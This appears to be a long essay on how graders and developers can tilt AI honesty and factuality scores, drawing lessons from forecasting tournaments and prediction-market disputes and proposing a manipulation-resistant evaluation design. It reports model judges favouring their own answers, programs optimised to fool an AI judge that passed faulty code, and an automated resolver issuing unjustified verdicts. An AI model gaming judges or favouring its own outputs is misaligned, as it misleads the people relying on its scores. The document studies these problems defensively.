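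Even a large difference between two models' scores is persuasive only if both models took the same test and the result holds under other defensible rules. The test is not the same if the definition of lying has changed, as it did when xAI stopped counting obvious role-play as lying.

Concern for reputation might also restrain graders. A company caught manipulating an honesty score would look especially bad. Developers do correct their mistakes in public. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after publishing them because it had run the evaluation with the wrong configuration. Anthropic removed a quotation from its system card for Claude Mythos Preview a day after publication because the quotation came from a different model.

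But these were plain errors, and someone could point to the right answer. Choosing the more flattering of two valid rules isn't an error and leaves no comparable evidence. Baumann and colleagues conclude that it is practically impossible to tell a manipulated analysis from a legitimate one afterwards. Reputation didn't stop Kurzweil either, though his predictions were in print and his critics were easy to find. He defended his readings and published a longer list of successes.

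### What developers disclose

To judge how much latitude a developer had over an honesty or factuality score, an outsider needs to know at least how the grader found the claims, who or what judged them, and how often people agreed with the verdicts. System cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models, don't always include this information.

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra for factual errors on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. The two reported measures are whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. OpenAI says Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The section on this test doesn't name the judge, explain how the judge decides what an answer claimed, or give the judge's rate of agreement with people.

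Those omissions affect the two measures differently. The second leaves the grader less freedom, because the user has already picked out the claim. The first depends on everything the grader counts as a claim, so it also depends on the answer's length. If each claim has a 2 percent chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has an 18 percent chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 33 percent chance. A model could improve on this measure just by writing less. OpenAI adjusts for length on HealthBench but describes no such adjustment here.

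The choice of conversations may also favour the new model, because earlier models made mistakes in them and would be expected to do badly on them again. OpenAI makes this point about a different test, in which the prompts were designed to get past the safety training of earlier models. It also warns that error rates on flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. A reader can't tell how much of the improvement would remain with another judge or another set of conversations, though neither problem shows that the improvement is false.

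Anthropic's honesty results are easier to examine where it uses outside benchmarks. For MASK, Ren and colleagues published the definition of a lie, most of the questions and a rate of agreement with human labels. A developer that uses such a test unchanged leaves many of the grading choices to others. Anthropic also reported how far Claude Mythos 5.1 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's own. Its November system card, for the next version, again has a section on self-serving bias, next to one on honesty, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Publishing a figure for this bias lets readers judge whether it is large enough to matter.

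The risk of choosing a standard after seeing the result also applies to safety decisions. Anthropic decides whether each new model needs stronger safeguards based partly on how much it helps experts with biological research. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next biological threshold, but complains that nobody knows what result would have reached it. Without a number set in advance, the developer can interpret any score as falling short.

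Outside organisations check some of this work. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment of how far the model could automate AI research. This agreement doesn't show whether Anthropic grades honesty fairly. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how transparent and verifiable they are. Such a review can show that a developer left out its extraction rule, but only someone with access to the answers can find out how a different rule would have changed the score.

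### Who would adjudicate

The obvious response to developers grading their own models is to have someone else do it, as *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes. The paper argues for public standards of truthfulness for AI systems and suggests that institutions should evaluate systems before release and judge complaints about them afterwards. Its proposed standard is that an AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", roughly statements it should have realised were likely to be false. This is easier to apply than a ban on lying, because the adjudicator doesn't have to establish what the model believed.

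They also warn that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. An adjudicator that can penalise false statements could also penalise unwelcome ones, and developers would then train their models to avoid unwelcome statements. Because so many people get information from the same few systems, the effect could be much greater than that of a biased newspaper or fact-checker.

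Grader latitude makes this danger harder to detect, because a captured adjudicator could change the score without calling a true statement false. If the town council controlled the adjudicator, it could use the lenient grader's list to approve the bike-lane reply. If opponents of the lanes won the next election, they could use the strict grader's list to condemn the same 25 words. In both cases, the adjudicator could publish its reasons and defend every line. Moving the decision from a company to a public body removes the company's interest in the score, but the new grader has just as many readings to choose from and may have interests of its own.

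## How forecasting tournaments settle what a question means

Forecasting tournaments limit graders' discretion by deciding what will count as a right answer before anyone answers. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, do the same with a great deal of money at stake. Losing bettors complain publicly, so the ways that criteria set in advance can fail are well documented.

### Fixed questions instead of punditry

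A commentator who predicts that China will become more aggressive next year is almost certain to claim success, because some event in any year will fit those words. The commentator can pick that event afterwards, as Kurzweil did with his own predictions.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament in which teams gave probabilities for the same questions, all with definite answers. The organisers used Brier scores to compare the teams. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) explains how his Good Judgment Project won. IARPA had thought it ambitious to beat the simple average of the crowd by 20 percent in the first year and 50 percent in the fourth, but the Good Judgment Project passed the fourth-year target in the first year. The organisers could not have measured this lead if the teams had answered different questions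 or disagreed about what had happened.

Fixed wording also means that forecasters bear the risk of misreading a question. One question asked whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some people read it as asking whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The investigators did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways, so those forecasters lost points for answering a different question.

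A good tournament question passes the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the whole future but couldn't read your mind could answer it without asking what you meant. "Will China become more aggressive?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as aggressive. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of the forecasting site Metaculus give similar examples. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" is unclear because countries now seldom declare war and often call their wars something else. For "Will the US decline as a world power?", the guidelines suggest several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the IMF's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

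Questions precise enough for a tournament tend to concern small things like Spanish bond yields, while policymakers want to know about Putin's intentions or the survival of the eurozone. Tetlock suggests asking many small questions about the same large one. For Chinese aggression, they might cover clashes with Japan, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending. When he presented the idea, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that each event could have its own cause, so the answers might not reveal anything about the large question. Tetlock agreed that they would prove nothing by themselves, but thought they could make one view of China more plausible than another. He would also like opposing camps to write ten or twenty questions each and then answer both sets, so that neither side controls the choice of questions.

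### Rewriting a vague question

The rules that say in advance what will count as yes or no are called resolution criteria. Suppose that in 2023, before the town built its bike lanes, someone had proposed the question "Will the bike lanes make cycling safer?" A careful writer could improve it in stages:

1. **Date and measure.** "Will the town have fewer cycling injuries in 2025 than in 2023?"
2. **Threshold.** "Will the town have at least 20 percent fewer cycling injuries in 2025 than in 2023?" A small random dip no longer counts as a yes.
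3. **Named source.** "The annual police figures will decide the answer."
4. **Fallback source.** "If the police publish no figures by 1 July 2026, the council's report will decide it."
5. **Fine print.** "Injuries to people on electric scooters don't count. The percentage is not rounded. Corrections after 1 July 2026 make no difference."

A clairvoyant could now answer the question without asking for clarification. If the police and council figures assumed earlier in the bike-lane case cover these two years, the answer is no, because the police recorded an 18 percent fall.

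But that answer depended on the writer's choices. It would have been yes with a threshold of 15 percent. It would also have been yes under the original threshold if the police had published their figures late, because the fallback source, the council, reported 27 percent. A fallback source should therefore measure as nearly as possible the same thing as the source it replaces.

The rewrite also dropped what the user of the bike-lane system cared about most, whether the lanes caused any improvement. The controlled study would settle that better than the police figures, but in 2023 nobody knew there would be one. A question about causes would also be impractical, because Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and weighing the evidence on causes would take much longer.

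### The letter and the spirit of a question

Precise criteria can settle a question in a way hardly anyone wanted. In 2025, the prediction market Kalshi took bets on how many people would watch the Oscars and promised to settle them with the number a major news source published. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, the *New York Times* published a figure minutes after the ceremony without calling it preliminary. The next day it published a higher one. Kalshi kept to the first figure, although the second was correct.

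In a similar case, the older betting site Tradesports offered bets on whether North Korea would launch a missile. Its rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had left North Korean airspace. North Korea launched one, but the department declined to comment, so Tradesports settled the question as no.

Polymarket, another large prediction market, asked whether the United States would invade Venezuela. It defined an invasion as "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". In January 2026, US forces bombed the country and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and the US government announced that it would "run the country". Polymarket settled on no, because the US did not seem to be trying to take territory. Some bettors had relied on the ordinary meaning of "invade", which the definition had replaced. The definition also left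 room for argument, because it depended on what the US intended but did not specify whose intentions counted.

Forecasters favour resolving a question by its letter, because they want to know exactly what they are predicting, while people who read forecasts favour its spirit, because they want to learn about the event itself. A question about the number of COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could easily become a question about how fast governments rolled out tests. An expert on testing would then do well, but readers would learn little about the disease from the forecast.

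Accountants face the same choice. American standards depend mostly on detailed rules, while international ones depend more on general principles such as consistency and full disclosure. Detailed rules make results predictable and are useful when nobody trusts the people who apply them. But clever people find loopholes in them, and changes in the world can create new ones. Principles are harder to evade, but someone trustworthy has to interpret them.

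One compromise is to use the question's intent only where its wording is ambiguous, and to follow clear wording even when the result looks silly. This would prevent most strained readings, but people disagree about which wording is clear. Kalshi could say that its Oscars rule was plain, and a bettor could reply that a number the newspaper replaced within a day was never really the audience figure.

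Better criteria can sometimes satisfy both sides. If Kalshi had promised to use the best published estimate one week after the ceremony, it would have reached the right number. Someone would have had to decide which estimate was best, but that is a smaller problem than knowingly paying out on a wrong figure.

### Who resolves the question

However good the criteria are, somebody has to apply them once the outcome is known. That person or group is the resolver, and each kind has different incentives:

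| Resolver | Where used | Reason to decide fairly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | Kalshi, Metaculus | The platform's reputation | The platform interprets its own rules |
| Token holders | Polymarket | Voters on the losing side lose tokens | Voters may also have bets |
| Expert panel | Questions that need judgement | Professional reputation | Forecasters have to predict opinions |
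| Agreed arbiter | Private bets | Both sides chose the arbiter | The decision can be hard to predict |

Kalshi leaves the decision about what a question means to a staff member with good judgement. Under its competition rules, Metaculus makes the final decision "at its sole discretion", but it removes the most obvious conflicts of interest. Employees, their close relatives and the people they live with can't compete, and the people who write questions don't resolve them. If Metaculus corrects a resolution after announcing the winners, it usually doesn't change the prizes. This is hard on forecasters who deserved one, but it means admitting a mistake costs the company little.

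Polymarket mostly relies on holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA to settle its questions. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within a set period, the answer stands. Anyone who objects has to put down an equal bond. The first objection usually sends the question back for a new proposal, and a second sends it to a vote of UMA holders.

Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each voter tries to guess how the others will vote. The correct answer is usually the easiest to converge on. Token holders also have a long-term reason to vote honestly, because UMA would lose value if people stopped trusting it.

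Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that neither incentive depends on how much someone could gain by corrupting a particular vote. A voter with a large enough bet could come out ahead even if their tokens lost value. Among 3,029 disputed Polymarket questions, the researchers found 24 in which the possible gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. They counted all the money still at stake as the possible gain, which is more than one attacker could usually win. It is still worrying that the largest markets have the weakest protection.

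The researchers propose letting anyone who posts a bond appeal to a more trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the tokens of anyone who voted for a false answer. In their simulations, rewards under $500 per question would attract enough honest voters in 99 percent of the cases the system could accept. But they exclude ambiguous questions, because a reviewer can't fairly punish voters when a question has no right answer.

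Expert panels can settle questions that no data source will. One proposal that Tetlock describes would have asked forecasters in 2015 whether a panel of Russia specialists would judge, at the end of 2016, that Russia had become more aggressive. Nobody would need to define "aggressive". Experts could also judge what would have been possible. Someone in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 a program could teach itself to play the board game Othello better than any human. If nobody had built one, someone reading the prediction literally would mark it wrong, while AI researchers could say whether the technology was good enough. But forecasters then have to predict what the experts will think, and whoever picks the experts influences the answer.

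Two people who bet against each other can agree on an arbiter. A 2016 bet was about whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. The nearest candidate was a company's test kitchen, which at first gave its food away. The two sides had to find an arbiter to decide what "restaurant", "regularly" and "sell" meant, and even the arbiter wasn't certain of the verdict.

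### An unclear word, a captured vote and a corrupted source

Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy stopped wearing suits when Russia invaded in 2022. In May 2025, Polymarket opened the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" In June he went to a NATO summit in a dark tailored jacket, a buttoned shirt and trousers. According to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*, a community-run Polymarket account posted that he was "in a suit", and more than $160 million depended on how the question was resolved.

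UMA voters were supposed to respect their earlier decision that a similar jacket was not a suit, but also to follow the media, which increasingly called his clothes a suit. They changed sides several times before settling on no. A well-known menswear writer said that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, although most people wouldn't think of it as one. The dispute was between a literal reading and a typical reader's understanding, and the question did not say which to use. UMA's co-founder denied that anyone had manipulated the vote, and he may well be right, since honest voters had good reasons to disagree.

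A year later, the word "permanent" held up an even larger payout. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that the United States and Iran had announced an interim agreement, while Polymarket's question required a "permanent" end to hostilities. The outcome went to a vote in which nine token holders controlled half the votes. A clairvoyant could say whether the peace would last, but voters in June 2026 could only look at what the agreement promised.

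The vote on Ukraine's mineral deal gave the wrong answer even though the facts were reasonably clear. Polymarket had asked whether Ukraine would agree to a deal with the US before April 2025. An apparent agreement in February collapsed after UMA voters had decided that it didn't count. According to Astral Codex Ten, people who had bet on yes waited until a time in March when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then argued again that the February agreement qualified. With two minutes left, a Polymarket employee announced that the answer should be no. Voters nearly always follow such announcements, but this one came too late for them to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to yes, and yes won with 99 percent.

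Accounts differ on who was responsible. Polymarket blamed a large UMA holder, while Astral Codex Ten also describes poorly informed voters going along with the group. Liu and colleagues agree that Ukraine had made no qualifying deal. The voters' near-unanimity was not evidence that they were right, because they were rewarded for agreeing with each other.

A resolver can also follow clear criteria and get the wrong answer because the evidence is false. Polymarket asked whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, and named the maps of the Institute for the Study of War, a respected research group, as its source. Bettors thought yes was very unlikely. A few hours before the deadline, the institute's map showed the town as captured, and Polymarket resolved the question as yes. The Russian advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the addition "unapproved"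 and dismissed a staff member.

Precise definitions of "suit" and "permanent" would have helped UMA voters, but better wording would not have fixed the mineral-deal vote or the Myrnohrad map question. The mineral-deal vote needed an appeal to someone who didn't stand to gain, and the map question needed a waiting period or a second source. A waiting period would also have given Kalshi the correct Oscars figure.

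People can even change the event itself to suit the criteria. At the end of a Coinbase earnings call, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange, read out a list of words because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. He had said them, so the resolver had no mistake to correct.

### How often disputes happen

Disputes are rare. In the most thorough count, *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructed Polymarket's records up to the end of November 2025 and found that people disputed 1,604 of 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1 percent. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) found 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1 percent of those settled through UMA. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found 558 disputed events among 140,582, or 0.4 percent, although people had traded $972 million on those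 558.

Many disputes are about timing rather than meaning. Of the 3,323 UMA votes that Liu and colleagues examined, 54 percent ended with the verdict that someone had proposed an answer too early. Only 2 percent ended in "unknown".

On the other hand, a question isn't necessarily clear just because nobody disputed it. Someone with $50 at stake is unlikely to risk a $750 bond, so ambiguity in small markets may go unchallenged. Polymarket also prevents some disputes by clarifying questions after they open. Nechepurenko found official clarifications to 1,350 of 185,550 questions, mostly issued before anyone had proposed an answer. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after a question opens, since they can alter what earlier forecasters were predicting.

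Disputes over questions are hard to predict. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules of 1,098 questions, half of which had led to disputes, and asked them to predict which ones would. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports, and only slightly from wording. Newer models might do better, but the suit question suggests why the task is difficult, since most people would have thought the word "suit" was clear enough before Zelenskyy wore the disputed jacket.

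### Annulment and automatic resolution

If a resolver can't settle a question fairly, it can annul the question, which withdraws it from scoring. On Metaculus, annulled questions no longer count towards a competition. Polymarket has to distribute the money staked on the question, so it can pay half to each side.

Annulment protects forecasters from arbitrary verdicts, but it also gives the resolver a way to change scores. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a probability of 0.9, and eight happen. The Brier score is 0.17. If the resolver annuls one of the two misses, the score improves to 0.10. The resolver should therefore decide whether to annul a question without looking at the forecasts.

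Researchers have begun to have language models resolve questions on their own. Wen and colleagues asked five models with web search to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the best agreed with UMA's final decision 89.6 percent of the time. The models were told to use only information from before the decision, but reports of the outcome were already online, and the searches may have returned some of them. Agreement with UMA is also an imperfect standard, because a model that got the mineral deal question right would have disagreed with the voters.

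In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (January 2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues built a system that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them, and they checked its resolutions against a person's careful work. The system produced 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other models then rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether a model could resolve it, and the system kept only those with top marks on all three. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, all about events in the last months of 2025.

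Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved each question. If they disagreed, Claude Opus 4.5 made the final decision. The results were:

| Resolution | Questions |
|---|---|
| Yes | 436 |
| No | 1,058 |
| Annulled | 5 |

The three Gemini copies disagreed on 131 questions. The two with identical instructions differed from each other on 70, and the third, which had different instructions, differed from each of them on about 100. So both chance and the wording of the instructions affected some verdicts.

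An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand, which took 13 minutes each on average. The automatic system had made four mistakes: one false yes, one false no, and two answers to questions that it should have annulled. The expert thought that three of the 100 needed annulment, so the system had caught only one. If that rate held for the full set, about 45 questions needed annulment, nine times as many as the system annulled. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the system clearly annulled too few questions. All five annulments came from Opus, and Gemini alone would have annulled nothing. Bosse and colleagues explain that Gemini tended to rely on the snippets in search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source.

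This bias is easy to miss because an unjustified yes or no looks like any other verdict. A model judge that checks an AI's claims may also tend to give a verdict when the evidence doesn't permit one.

The questions' sources caused more trouble than their wording. All three questions required data that did not exist. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one set, and the other two questions named sources that never published the figures. A fallback source might have made it possible to resolve them.

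Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of their questions need annulment, compared with about 8 percent on Metaculus. The comparison somewhat favours their system, because all its questions closed within about three months, while Metaculus also has some that stay open for years. Other expert forecasters found more problems, rejecting 12 of a set of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Still, an error rate of around 4 percent is good for a task that people also find difficult, and the study shows that models can apply criteria quite well when someone has fixed them in advance.

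### When the answer comes before the question

A forecaster answers a question that someone has already fixed, whereas a grader decides which questions an AI system's prose has answered after the system has written it. The grader of the bike-lane reply has to choose whether it answered "How far did injuries fall?" or "What did the council report?", and may already know that the reply is wrong on the first reading and right on the second. The writer of the 2023 question, by contrast, had to pick a threshold without knowing that the police figure would be 18 percent.

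Forecasters can also read the criteria, ask for a clarification or skip the question. This is the best argument for resolving a question exactly as worded, since people who have staked money or reputation on the wording deserve to have it followed. A model whose answer is graded afterward had no access to the grader's wording and no chance to dispute it. The grader should instead follow the wording of the answer, because users relied on that.

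A tournament also gets its probabilities directly from the forecasters, so nobody has to turn "probably" into a number.

Evaluators can fix the question before the model answers, as tournaments do and as MASK does with its propositions. But they learn nothing about the other claims in a long answer, and people mostly use AI systems to get answers in prose. Each Polymarket question also concerns a single outcome, while one reply about bike lanes can raise four or more questions, none of which the user wrote down.

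Graders have one advantage over tournaments, because much of the evidence they need already exists when the model answers. They can save copies of their sources so that a later change to a map or web page won't affect the verdict. They can also set general rules before they see any answers, but those rules leave hard cases to judgement. UMA's voters had a rule about following the media and still had to decide whether a particular jacket was part of a suit.

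## Designing an honesty evaluation that is hard to manipulate

Grading free-form answers always involves choices. An evaluator can settle most of them before anyone knows which model each choice favours, and publish a record of the rest. The nine steps below attempt this. Researchers have tested several of them separately, but the combination is a proposal.

| Step | Manipulation it blocks | Evidence | Main cost |
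|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose fixed propositions, free prose or both | Picking the claims after reading the answer | MASK already fixes its propositions | Fixed propositions miss everything else in the answer |
| 2. Publish the grading rules first | Trying many rules and keeping the best | Good in other sciences, little in AI | Planning time, and some bad rules |
| 3. Extract claims blind | Choosing the reading that suits a model | Good for people, mixed for model judges | An extractor from an uninvolved developer |
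| 4. Freeze the claim record | Rewording claims after learning the verdict | Small trials | Very little |
| 5. Have a different party check truth | Fitting claims and verdicts to each other | Indirect | A second organisation |
| 6. Allow a time-limited challenge | Correcting only the errors that hurt one side | In use for hardware benchmarks | Several weeks |
| 7. Annul by rule and report the rate | Dropping inconvenient claims | Common in forecasting, a proposal for prose | Some claims get no verdict |
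| 8. Have people audit a random sample | Relying on a biased or careless model judge | Good | Expert time |
| 9. Report the range of scores | Publishing only the flattering setting | Tested on preferences, not honesty | Extra runs and a less quotable result |

### Fixed propositions or free prose

For the bike-lane system, an evaluator could choose the proposition "The lanes made cycling safer" in advance and record only whether the reply commits to yes, no or neither. This would miss the rest of the reply and let a developer train a model to be careful only about the kinds of proposition the test covers.

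Some evaluators keep free prose but make it easier to grade by telling the model how to write. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, told GPT-5.4 to answer in six or seven specific sentences without hedging, because hedged language can "smuggle errors past verification". The worry is reasonable, but an evaluation that forbids hedging can't measure how well a model hedges. The best design probably uses both fixed propositions, for the main comparison between models, and a sample of ordinary answers, to find errors that the propositions miss.

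### Publishing the rules first

Before anyone sees an answer, the evaluator should publish:

- the reading standard, including whether implied claims count
- the hedge table, with a value for unhedged sentences and a rule for how far a hedge reaches
- how to split sentences, and which sources count as evidence
- the penalty for wrong answers and the treatment of abstentions
- the model judge's exact version, instructions and scale
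- the alternative settings that the final range will cover

Even the grading scale can affect the scores. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded the same answers on a five-point scale and on less common ones, such as −2.35 to 7.85. After conversion to a 0–100 scale, the average scores on some tests differed by up to about three points.

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting data. It has long been normal for clinical trials, and psychologists adopted it after many of their published findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would explain this, although researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways. To show how much freedom researchers have in experiments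 on language models, Vaccaro tested in 2,430 ways whether an irrelevant number shifts a model's estimates. Depending on the settings, the number pulled the estimates strongly towards it, had no effect, or pushed them away.

In Vaccaro's template, researchers are asked to report how many versions of their instructions they tried beforehand, because a developer could test fifty sets of rules in private and preregister the one that gives its model the best score. This safeguard relies on the developer's honesty. A stronger protection is to have an outside party write the test questions after the rules are public. The developer can still guess which rules will suit its model, but can't try them on the actual test before choosing.

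The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is much use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments are the easiest to repeat until one gives the desired result. This point is even stronger for grading, because regrading stored answers under a new rule may cost nothing.

Developers could also commit in advance to how they will interpret the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered those criteria publicly or with a credible third party. Following that standard would have answered Mowshowitz's complaint about the biological threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks whether a public plan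 existed before anyone built the evaluation.

Preregistration has drawbacks. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that researchers in other fields found that it caused stress and lengthened projects, though they still recommended it. The paper also reports that AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration. Rules fixed early can also turn out to be bad. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) set a rule in advance for admitting tasks to an experiment, and the rule excluded all four tasks. Gozel ran them anyway and reported the rule as a design error. Preregistration made this change of plan visible.

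### Extracting claims blind

Whoever lists the claims should not know which model wrote the answer or what the evidence shows. Otherwise they can pick the reading that leads to the verdict they want, as both graders of the bike-lane reply did.

Most of the evidence on blinding comes from medicine. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated its effect on subjective yes-or-no outcomes by about 36 percent. When reviewers pooled subjective and objective outcomes, the difference disappeared. Earlier reviews cited in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* put the exaggeration at 27 to 68 percent. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the certainty of the evidence as low for comparisons between different trials and moderate for comparisons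 within the same trial. Deciding what a sentence asserts is more like assessing a subjective outcome than an objective one, so blinding should help human graders.

Hiding names does less to reduce bias when the judges are models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was 2.94 places. Answer quality can't explain this, because the comparison is between different judges' rankings of the same answer. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias shrank slightly, by 0.09 places. The judges probably favoured a familiar style, or had the same idea of a good answer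 when judging as when writing.

The extractor should therefore come from a developer with no model in the test. If that isn't possible, the evaluation can use several extractors from different developers, since relying on one judge is risky. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, GPT-4o-mini scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points above the average of the other judges, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for answers from other developers' models.

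Knowing who wrote an answer may affect its grade less when the question is factual. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, compared anonymous and named grading on 58 questions and found a negligible effect on the factual ones. Only one of 18 pairings of judge and model showed a statistically significant difference on factual questions, about what chance would produce. They report larger effects on political topics, but these come from small groups of questions and many comparisons.

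A model that extracts claims can use what it already knows even if the evaluator withholds the evidence. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed by hand a sample of the kind of output Claimify produces, they found that adding outside knowledge to a claim was one of the two most common errors. An extractor might also correct a false statement without flagging the change, and the original would go unchecked. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore instructs the extractor to copy each claim exactly as written, even if it looks wrong.

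The extractor can copy only stated claims, because implied claims don't appear in the text. It should list the two kinds separately and link each implied claim to the words that suggest it.

### Freezing the claim record and checking the facts

The claim record is a published list that links each extracted claim to its source words, its confidence and, later, its verdict. The grader should freeze the claims before anyone checks them. Otherwise, someone could change "Injuries fell by about 30 percent" to "Injuries fell" after seeing the police figure.

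A grader can commit to a record without revealing it by publishing its hash, a short code that software computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. Pardasani and Singh use hashes to make a judge lock in its score before learning which model wrote the answer. They put the hashes on a blockchain, but a dated public registry would do. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) used a simpler method, saving scores in files that allow new entries but reveal any change to old ones. Both methods take little effort, but they prove only that the record is unchanged. The extractor could still have known the model's name or done poor work.

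A party other than the extractor should then check the claims. VeriFastScore, a program that extracts and checks claims in one pass with search results available, missed claims in about 29 percent of the cases that one of its developers examined. *VeriFastScore* (2025) suggests that poor evidence contributed to the omissions. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers examined 410 claims from a separate extraction step and found one factual error and 13 claims that lacked context. The two audits used different texts and counted different faults, so they are only weak evidence that separation helps. A better argument for separation is that an extractor who never learns the verdicts can't adjust the claims to fit them.

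The checker, unlike the extractor, needs to see the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges looking for errors had F1 scores of about 0.2 without the source text and 0.34 to 0.48 with it. But the checker should not see an expected score. *Cross-Task Dissociation* reports that a judge gave higher scores when its instructions included the average human score.

To score honesty, the evaluator also has to establish what the model believed. Once the record is frozen, someone can use separate conversations to ask the model a neutral question about each claim, as MASK does for its fixed propositions.

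### Judges that commit to an answer first

A checker can also solve the task itself before seeing the claim, commit to its solution, and accept the claim only if it matches. Gozel calls this commit-first judging, and cites earlier work by Zhou in which a judge that saw the answer while reasoning accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers, while a judge that committed first accepted 1.2 percent. Yet Gozel found that none of the 24 relevant default settings in eight widely used software frameworks worked this way.

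Gozel's experiment tested how reliable a judge remains when someone optimises against it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs from each round guided the next. Half of each program's score came from tests visible during the search and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests showed whether the programs worked.

| Task | Programs that scored well but failed the hidden tests, ordinary judging (two runs of 96) | The same, commit-first judging |
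|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. Having the judge commit to its own solution first fixed this, because that solution was correct. On the second task, the judge's solution was wrong, so programs with the same mistake scored well. An evaluator can check for this beforehand by having the judge attempt some of the tasks, which cost Gozel about 15 pence.

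The experiment covers only four small programming tasks, and two were so easy that the search had nothing to exploit. Gozel also declares a commercial interest as the founder of Evaluator Integrity, a company that will assess automated evaluators. Both results suit the company, since they suggest that judges need assessing whichever method they use. But Gozel published the tests and the record of every run, so others can recompute the figures.

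To apply the method to the bike-lane reply, the checker would answer "By how much did cycling injuries fall?" from the police records before seeing the figure of 30 percent. This use of the method is a proposal. It should work well where documents contain the answer, and badly where the checker would have to judge cause and effect itself.

### Challenges and annulment

The developer and a critic should both get to object before the scores are final. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, already has such a process. Companies that submit results have a week to file objections to their rivals' submissions, citing the offending lines and the rule they break. The rival responds the following week, and a committee decides. Every company must review at least one other submission. The companies sit on the committee and may vote on their own cases, because MLPerf relies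 on a balance of interests instead of excluding people who have a stake.

An honesty evaluation with one developer and one critic has no such balance, so someone without a stake should decide objections. Each objection should cite a line in the claim record and a published rule. The grader should apply each successful objection to every model's answers. A developer who persuades the committee to accept looser rounding would then help its competitors too, which removes much of the reason to ask for it.

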